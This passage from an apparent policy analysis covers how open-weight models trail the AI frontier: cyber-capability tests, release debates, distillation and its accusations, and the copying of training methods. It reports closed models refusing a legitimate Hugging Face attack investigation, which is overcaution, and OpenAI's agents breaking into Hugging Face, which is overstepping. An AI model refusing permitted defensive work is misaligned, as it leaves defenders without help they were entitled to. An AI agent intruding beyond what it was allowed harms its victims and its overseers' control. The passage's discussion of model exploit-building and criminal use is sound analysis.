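| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier on its cyber index | 6–7 months |

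AISI reported in July 2026 that open models trailed by four to seven months, less than in 2025. Epoch AI's figure from October falls at the top of that range. The two figures are compatible but don't establish a trend, because the models and tests differ. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. Those networks also lack the defenders and alarms that a real intruder would face.

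The four-month figure is based on GLM-5.2 matching models from February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports early joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). K3 completed 17 steps of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the leading models reached the most serious outcome for about 20 of 41 flaws, and K3 for none.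 The gap in cyber ability was large, even though K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index at the time.

A criminal may already prefer a weaker open model that complies to a stronger closed model that refuses. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do, but the versions on sale have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that both solved reliably.

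### Whether defenders used the months

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.ai did something similar on a smaller scale with GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Z.ai first gave the model only to chosen security partners and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. But Axios reported the restricted access on 14 August and the weights were public before the end of the month, so the partners had a head start of weeks at most.

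Governments were slower. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and industry confusion about how to measure the risk were holding up preparations. The White House later set up a voluntary review of the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the review didn't cover open ones.

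Even defenders who want to move quickly may not be able to. Most attacks exploit flaws that already have a fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that organisations leave these flaws open because security teams have to test each update so that it doesn't crash their systems, and many updates mean switching something off. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security fixes. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then, had done the same for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

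The tests weren't identical, so GLM-5.3 may still be well behind Mythos Preview. But for this one skill, people outside Anthropic had about two months between the June report and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. That may have been long enough for a browser maker to start shipping fixes sooner after writing them, but it was certainly not long enough for every hospital to change how it installs updates.

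Misuse of open models has also begun. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Researchers at another security firm, Dream, found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither finding shows how much the models added to what the attackers could already do, and nobody has counted the attacks that better preparation prevented. The buffer seems to have helped software makers and a few well-connected organisations much more than everyone else.

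### Arguments for and against release

Supporters of open weights point out that defenders need capable models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help investigate. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. Hugging Face finished the investigation with Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites the case as evidence that a closed model's guardrails can themselves be a security problem.

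Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue less than it seems to, because an AI company with expert staff could set up a large open model in the middle of an emergency and very few other victims could. Closed developers might also solve the problem of refusals more narrowly by giving verified defenders versions with looser safeguards, as Anthropic already does.

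The stronger argument for open models concerns power. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 companies and organisations signed in July, says that open models create competition in chips, hosting and applications as well as among model developers, and let customers keep control of their data. It adds that relying on a handful of closed models puts critical technology in few hands and creates single points of failure. Brookings warns that the firms controlling those models could also capture their regulators. Many of the signatories, including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and dozens of hosting companies, make money when people run open models. But OpenAI and Google also signed, though both keep their best models closed. Anthropic isn't among the signatories, but it opposed blanket bans on open-weight models days later, according to SiliconANGLE's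 *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

During a takeoff this benefit would be limited. Capable open-weight models prevent a leader from monopolising the abilities of six months ago, but the leader can still monopolise its newest abilities, and those are what would make it dangerous if progress became very fast.

The main argument against release is that it is permanent. The signatories of the letter accept that a developer loses control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that policy should target demonstrated harms. If harm appears after a release, however, a government can only restrict later models.

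The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a middle course of judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is sensible for single decisions, and it explains why publishing the fifth model of a given strength does little harm, but it works badly for a series of releases. If ten releases each raise the floor slightly, every one of them may pass, even though nobody would have approved the total rise in one step. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models more openly if they pass a rigorous risk assessment and restricting access to the rest. That would deal with the problem if every developer of strong models took part, but at present they don't have to.

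*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are released.

### Why laboratories open and close their models

A follower has more to gain from openness than a leader does. Its model isn't the best, so it can't charge the highest price, and giving the model away wins users it might not otherwise reach. Lambert thinks Alibaba's small Qwen models do this well, because they bring developers to Alibaba's cloud business. Moonshot says it opened K3 to speed up the spread of advanced AI and to promote research. Its licence also lets it earn money from companies that run K3 for others, while anyone who can run the model for their own use can do so for free. Interconnected notes that almost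 every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the licence's $20 million threshold, so nearly all of them need an agreement with Moonshot. Openness also has political support in China. In July Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to openness in AI as a strategy.

Those incentives weaken as a follower gets closer to the frontier, where a closed model could earn more and an open one could do more damage. Several Chinese developers changed course in late 2026:

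- Alibaba, which had only just promised to open its top line, launched its next flagship without weights.
- Tencent and Moonshot kept publishing weights but reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release.
- DeepSeek announced in December that it may stop publishing the weights of models at or beyond its risk limits in any of four areas: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. An internal analysis would have to document a margin of safety first, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

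Pressure from Beijing probably explains part of this. In October China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, which could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. Ding and Anderson present Alibaba's decision as part of the same retreat from offensive cyber ability. The decision could equally be commercial, since customers have to pay Alibaba for a model they can't download.

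Some American companies have instead moved toward open weights. In 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight models since 2019, and Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, though neither company has released the weights of its strongest systems.

The new caution can slow the floor's rise but can't lower it. Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but K3 and GLM-5.3 had been public since the summer, with whatever offensive abilities they had. How much caution slows the rise depends on very few companies. On Raschka's measure, Ergo's lag was twelve weeks longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so if Moonshot had kept its flagship closed, as Alibaba did, defenders could have had up to twelve more weeks.

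## Training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation)

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, but they sell access to those models, and other developers can train on the answers. If most of followers' progress comes from distillation, they resemble the pure copier, and leaders could widen the gap by refusing to serve them. If distillation supplies only a small part, refusing would barely change the lag.

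### How it works

Distillation takes four steps:

1. The developer writes or collects prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as coding or physics.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the weaker model (the student) to predict the saved text one token at a time.

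Researchers call step 4 supervised fine-tuning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says the dataset for this step usually has about a million prompts, and thinks that good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. The saved reasoning also matters a great deal, because a student trained only on final answers has to infer how the teacher reached them. Lambert considers data without the reasoning very hard to train on.

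A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, clean up old training data or write new exercises. Lambert's Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as rather benign work of this kind, with developers using a strong model to process and refine data they already have.

The word "distillation" first had a narrower meaning. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. Suppose a teacher is continuing the sentence "The conference took place in" and gives Geneva 60%, Vienna 30% and Paris 10% (invented numbers). If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, training makes this sum as small as possible:

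−Σ p(w) log q(w)

The sum is smallest when the student also gives 60%, 30% and 10%. A developer who sees only the teacher's text gets one word per sample, such as "Geneva", and training then minimises −log q(Geneva), which pushes the student toward Geneva alone. Over many samples the student learns the same probabilities either way, because the teacher writes "Vienna" about three times in ten, but the developer has to pay for every sample.

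Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the output probabilities that the original distillation method needs, so distillers today train on the text these models generate, also known as synthetic data. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can see every probability.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

Developers routinely distill their own models, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls a legitimate way to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A leading lab can also train its public models on the outputs of a stronger model that it never releases. Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer their customers official ways to distill.

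The terms of service prohibit using the answers to build a competing model. American companies have rarely enforced this rule. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers in the United States worried about it in 2022 and 2023 but later stopped because nobody had acted against them. Companies outside China have also been accused of breaking it. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026), OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its outputs to train models at his company xAI.

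Developers can avoid the legal problem by using an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation. The American startup Thinking Machines did the main training of its Inkling model itself, but began the fine-tuning with text from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that using GPT or Claude outputs in the same way would have broken the rules. American companies and agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi on American models. If so, American startups that train on Kimi's outputs may be indirectly gaining some of those models' abilities.

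### How much compute it saves

Some of the best public evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
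| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student has a fifth of the teacher's active parameters and reaches 95% of its score on MATH, but only about 70% on the two harder tests. The smallest student also does fairly well on MATH, but its 33.8% on GPQA isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Someone who saw only the MATH scores would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability the students had gained.

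DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, which is small compared with the trillions developers use to pre-train large models. Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the students, so this data only had to improve their reasoning.

Epoch AI converts these scores into compute reductions by estimating how much pre-training compute a model would need to score as well without distillation. The students needed at least 100 times less compute to reach their MATH scores and several times less to reach their GPQA scores. Because the reduction depends so heavily on the test, it can't describe the model's ability in general.

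The evidence on broader ability is thinner:

- Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats six-fold as the most that distillation could have contributed there.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though on some other tests the mini models did much worse.

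One of these cases is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Some Chinese developers have about a tenth of a leading American company's compute, so distillation would probably help them a lot without fully making up the difference. If it cut the compute they needed by a factor of four, for example, their ten-fold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

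### What a student can't get from its teacher

Small student models lose breadth because they have less room to store facts. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on questions that depend on recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

A student also improves mainly in the areas its prompts cover. Training on a million solved maths problems, for example, mainly improves its maths. A developer can therefore prepare a model for public tests by distilling answers to similar questions.

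The biggest limit on distillation comes from reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts must be the model's own because the aim is to change what that model does. Generating them takes most of the compute in this stage, and a follower can't save that compute by buying another model's attempts.

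Distillation can still help reinforcement learning get started. If a model fails a type of problem in all of 1,000 attempts, for example, reinforcement learning has no successes to build on. If training on some distilled examples lets the model succeed 20 times, reinforcement learning can begin. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful for this purpose, when a developer moves into an area where its models are weak. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

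Even here a teacher isn't essential. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that DeepSeek's original R1 paper described a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from a teacher's reasoning. It was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. A developer can also have its model try each problem many times and train on the best attempts. Millidge thinks the harder problems, which every lab has to solve for itself, are building varied exercises that a model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably.

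Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. Researchers have seen a strong model's outputs make a student worse for reasons that were hard to predict, and Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model. A developer therefore can't count on improving its own model by buying outputs from the top-ranked one.

A student model trained only to imitate can't learn anything that isn't in the teacher's outputs, but few developers stop at imitation. If a teacher solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only those six, the student learns from better examples than the teacher's average output. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. He concludes that a Chinese model trained partly on American outputs could pass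 the American frontier, though he thinks this unlikely. The extra ability would have to come from the follower's own filtering, reinforcement learning and research.

### The accusations of 2026

American officials had suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models since R1 came out in January 2025. Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

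| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, alternatives to politically sensitive replies |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Nearly all of a follower's lag therefore comes from what it does with a new leader's answers after collecting them.

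Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. But other companies made similar claims in the same month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation. Google's threat researchers described similar attempts against Gemini and said they had increased over the previous year.

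The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he conceded that the copies don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes his worry that they can still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

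In the same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would have the government identify the distillers, list them publicly and allow sanctions against them. Neither the memorandum nor the committee's vote imposed any penalty. In June, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) described the two together as groundwork for a response.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and "not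 merely a supplement".

China has rejected the accusations each time. A foreign ministry spokesman called the April claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. It argued that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) describes the April memorandum as an attempt to keep access to the best AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests.

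Critics also accuse American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. Millidge adds that these companies pay human experts large sums to solve problems and write down their reasoning, so in his view they distill from people much as Chinese companies distill from their models. The comparison describes the technique fairly, but the experts agreed to sell their work for training, and Anthropic didn't agree to that use of its models' outputs.

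American companies also object to distillation on safety grounds. A developer that collects only a teacher model's coding answers gets no examples of it refusing to help with a weapon, so the student can gain the skill without learning to refuse. Several companies judge their releases by marginal risk, so Wildeford and Bearman argue that a capable Chinese model with few safeguards can help an American company justify a riskier release of its own.

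### How much of the followers' progress it explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. But how much a company collected is a poor guide to how much its model improved. Lambert's February estimates, based on Anthropic's figures, show how much the two can differ.

He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot together 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the equivalent stage of its training, and Lambert thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model. At $15 per million tokens, Moonshot's price for the output of Kimi K3, it would cost about $2 million to $6 million. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent about $18 billion on research compute since 2024, according to Epoch AI data that Wildeford and Bearman cite. Lambert sees distillation partly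 as a way for companies that can't get enough chips to rent some of the leaders' compute.

He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next large model. But by his own assumption about their length, they contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen students. That many tokens can matter a good deal to a small model even if they hardly matter to a flagship. Anthropic also counted only the use it detected on its own service, and the companies may have used other American models far more.

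Even so, Lambert wrote in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and that any effect on their lag would be hard to measure. By the summer he thought distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's final performance than it used to. Millidge similarly expects that losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese developers, since China has plenty of experts who could write training examples. He thinks the developers prefer to distill mainly because it's cheaper and less trouble.

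The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before Moonshot began selling K3. The allegation is possible, because MiniMax's quick switch shows that a company can start collecting data within a day. But developers normally add distilled examples at the start of post-training, with months of other work to follow, so Fable 5 could have contributed only a little. The agencies may have unpublished evidence.

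Their account of DeepSeek has a similar problem with dates. They list models that DeepSeek allegedly drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so careless drafting might explain the mismatch, but the list is weak evidence about the original R1.

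A model's writing can suggest that it was trained on another model's outputs. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that their developers trained them on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI mentions attempts to identify a model's training sources from the words it overuses, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Millidge notes that AI reasoning is now all over the internet, so developers could train a model on some by accident. Such evidence can show that distillation took place but reveals little about how much it helped.

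Other explanations for the followers' speed are plausible. Lambert and Brand suggest that Chinese labs build models for less money, have far more chips than they did a generation ago, and have begun buying training data from outside suppliers. Any of these could produce a short lag even if the labs never trained on Claude's outputs.

Wildeford and Bearman take a middle position. They call the size of the effect unclear and disputed, and accept that Chinese companies make real advances of their own. But they think distillation makes those companies look more independent than they are, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Similarly, a government that judges the followers by their benchmark scores will overestimate how fast they could move without a leader to follow, and so underestimate how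 long they would need to catch up.

On present evidence, distillation probably saves followers time and money each time the leaders open up a new area, but probably doesn't account for most of the followers' progress. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI strategy would be much more convincing if they could show a follower stalling after it lost access to stronger models' outputs.

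### What countermeasures can do

Providers can make distillation harder. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use and has tightened its checks on the kinds of account that people abuse most. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives the examples of shallower reasoning, a deliberately inconsistent style, or a weaker model swapped in without telling the user.

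Each of these measures can hurt honest customers. eSecurity Planet points out that large businesses can produce some of the same signals as distillers, so a high volume of requests doesn't prove distillation. If a provider gives worse answers to accounts it merely suspects, without telling them, some ordinary companies will pay full price for a degraded service. Hiding a model's reasoning probably hurts distillers most, since the reasoning is the most useful part of the data. OpenAI hides it by default, and Lambert thinks Google probably began to do the same with Gemini because it feared distillation. But hiding the reasoning also keeps users from using it to check answers.

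Companies would detect more distillation if they shared information, since a distiller blocked by one company can move to another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already belong to a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but antitrust concerns limit what they share. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* asks the US antitrust authorities to confirm that sharing narrow security information is legal, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

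Private defences don't remove the incentive to distil, because a company that gets caught loses some accounts but keeps the data. *The Case for Imposing Costs* therefore recommends that the US government cut distillers off from American technology and, if they persist, block them from the financial system. These measures could seriously harm American companies. American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and sanctions on Moonshot would raise hard legal questions for them. China could also respond by restricting exports of the rare earths that American industry depends on.

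Kratsios expects models built through distillation to hold up poorly as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That would be true of a company that only copied, but a follower with good reinforcement learning keeps its skills and training tasks when it loses access to a teacher model. It can also switch to an open-weight teacher, which Lambert suggests may be easier to distill from because developers can modify it. No countermeasure removes the data that followers have already collected. The only sure way to stop distillation of a new model is to withhold it from the public, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon give up selling access.

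Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an effective ban would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent labs most and large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance less, because the large companies have their own data from devices and video. Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the strongest open-weight models of 2026, are both independents. Blocking distillation might therefore slow the rise of the capability floor more than it slowed Chinese AI as a whole, which would give defenders more warning time and a leader slightly more room to pause.

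## Copying methods with less computing power

Even if a leading lab prevented all distillation, other labs would still follow it by copying its methods. Researchers talk to friends at other companies, take what they know to new jobs, and infer methods from papers and the behavior of released models. Knowing a method helps a follower less than having the leader's weights or a set of its model's outputs, because the follower still has to write the code, collect the data and pay for its own training run, often using about a tenth of the leader's compute.

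A breakthrough can help other developers just by showing that something is possible, because they then know the work is worthwhile and put a lot of effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Its example is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind showed could predict the shapes of proteins. Outsiders at first knew only the rough outline of its design. Working from that outline, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it on the day DeepMind published the full details. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

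### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, 130 days later. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, OpenAI had started from a conventional model, perhaps GPT-4o, and trained it further to reason at length without mistakes. Customers saw only o1's final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. So DeepSeek knew what kind of model to start from and could see from o1's scores how much the extra training helped, but it had to find a training procedure that worked.

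It already had most of the ingredients. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* traces them through the company's work in 2024, above all its conventional model V3, released that December. V3's quality mattered because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. DeepSeek had also published a cheap form of reinforcement learning, called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in earlier work. For R1 it worked roughly like this:

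1. The model writes a group of answers to each question in a batch (probably 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions).
2. A program checks the answers to maths and coding problems, and sometimes another model grades them.
3. The developer compares each answer's score with the average for its group.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much at once.
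5. The cycle repeats, about 8,000 times in all.

This produced R1-Zero, which learned without a teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek then used some of R1-Zero's cleaned-up answers to give V3 a more stable and readable start, and ran reinforcement learning again. Finally, it fine-tuned V3 on about 600,000 samples of the resulting reasoning, which took very little computing power. Graphcore's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports* credits the company with the "(re-)discovery" of effective reinforcement learning for language models, which seems about right.

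The published details are good enough to estimate the compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 3 trillion trillion. The first round of reinforcement learning generated some 2 trillion tokens and added about 0.6 trillion trillion operations. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for o1, so the figure in the table is Epoch AI's guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little compute on the extra training.

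| | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | About 40 (a guess) | About 4 |
| Reasoning visible to users | A summary | All of it |
| DeepSeek's 11 shared benchmarks | Ahead on 6 | Ahead or level on 5 |
| Price per million output tokens | $60 | $2.20 |

The price difference exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, since Epoch AI attributes most of it to OpenAI's large markup. R1's famously low cost is also easy to misread. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's main training run cost about $5.3 million, and Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost another $1 million. Heise online's *Deepseek-R1* says DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure can only cover the last stage, turning V3 into R1. Epoch AI's higher estimate for that stage relied on a batch size that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed. Epoch AI's totals also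 exclude salaries and all earlier experiments.

Anthropic may have copied o1 faster than DeepSeek did. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had far more compute than DeepSeek and has not been accused of needing o1's outputs to do so.

### Why an old capability gets cheaper

R1 is an extreme case of a common trend, the falling cost of training AI to a given level of performance. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces such declines to chips that give more computation per dollar (about twice as much every two years) and better algorithms that get more performance out of each computation.

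The term "better algorithms" is slightly misleading for language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If methods had improved ten-fold a year, V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs aren't very different. Much of the improvement probably comes from data. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it, choose the mix carefully and add synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want, including examples distilled from stronger models.

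The rest may come from a few ideas that help more at larger scale. In small experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM. In experiments thirty times larger, it needed 26 times less. Even these experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so nobody knows how long the advantage keeps growing. If most good ideas work this way, a follower that copies the leader's method perfectly will still gain less from it, because its training runs are smaller.

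### How fast it gets cheaper

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest well-known estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the paper finds each model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it, then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed is falling. Across thirteen scores, the median fall is 16-fold a year and the weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

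The trends for individual scores are very noisy. The compute needed to score 45 fell 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed to score 50 fell only two-fold. One reason is that the first model to reach 45, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 45 with much less about a week later, too soon for methods to have improved that much. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, but MIRI's post reports that leaving both out lowers the average only to 44-fold and doesn't change the median.

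Two Alibaba models provide a better check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes many more tokens per answer and costs more to run, so higher costs for customers offset part of the saving in training.

Epoch AI's figures are lower. An often-cited 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, found that the computing power needed fell three-fold each year. Their later work found a six-fold yearly fall using a statistical model and about ten-fold using lines like MIRI's. Epoch AI now guesses ten-fold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from two-fold to 50-fold. After allowing for weaknesses in its method, MIRI guesses 20-fold, with an interval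 from two-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's interval lies entirely within MIRI's, and both guesses depend on public benchmarks, which developers increasingly train for. About ten-fold a year seems a reasonable working figure for general ability.

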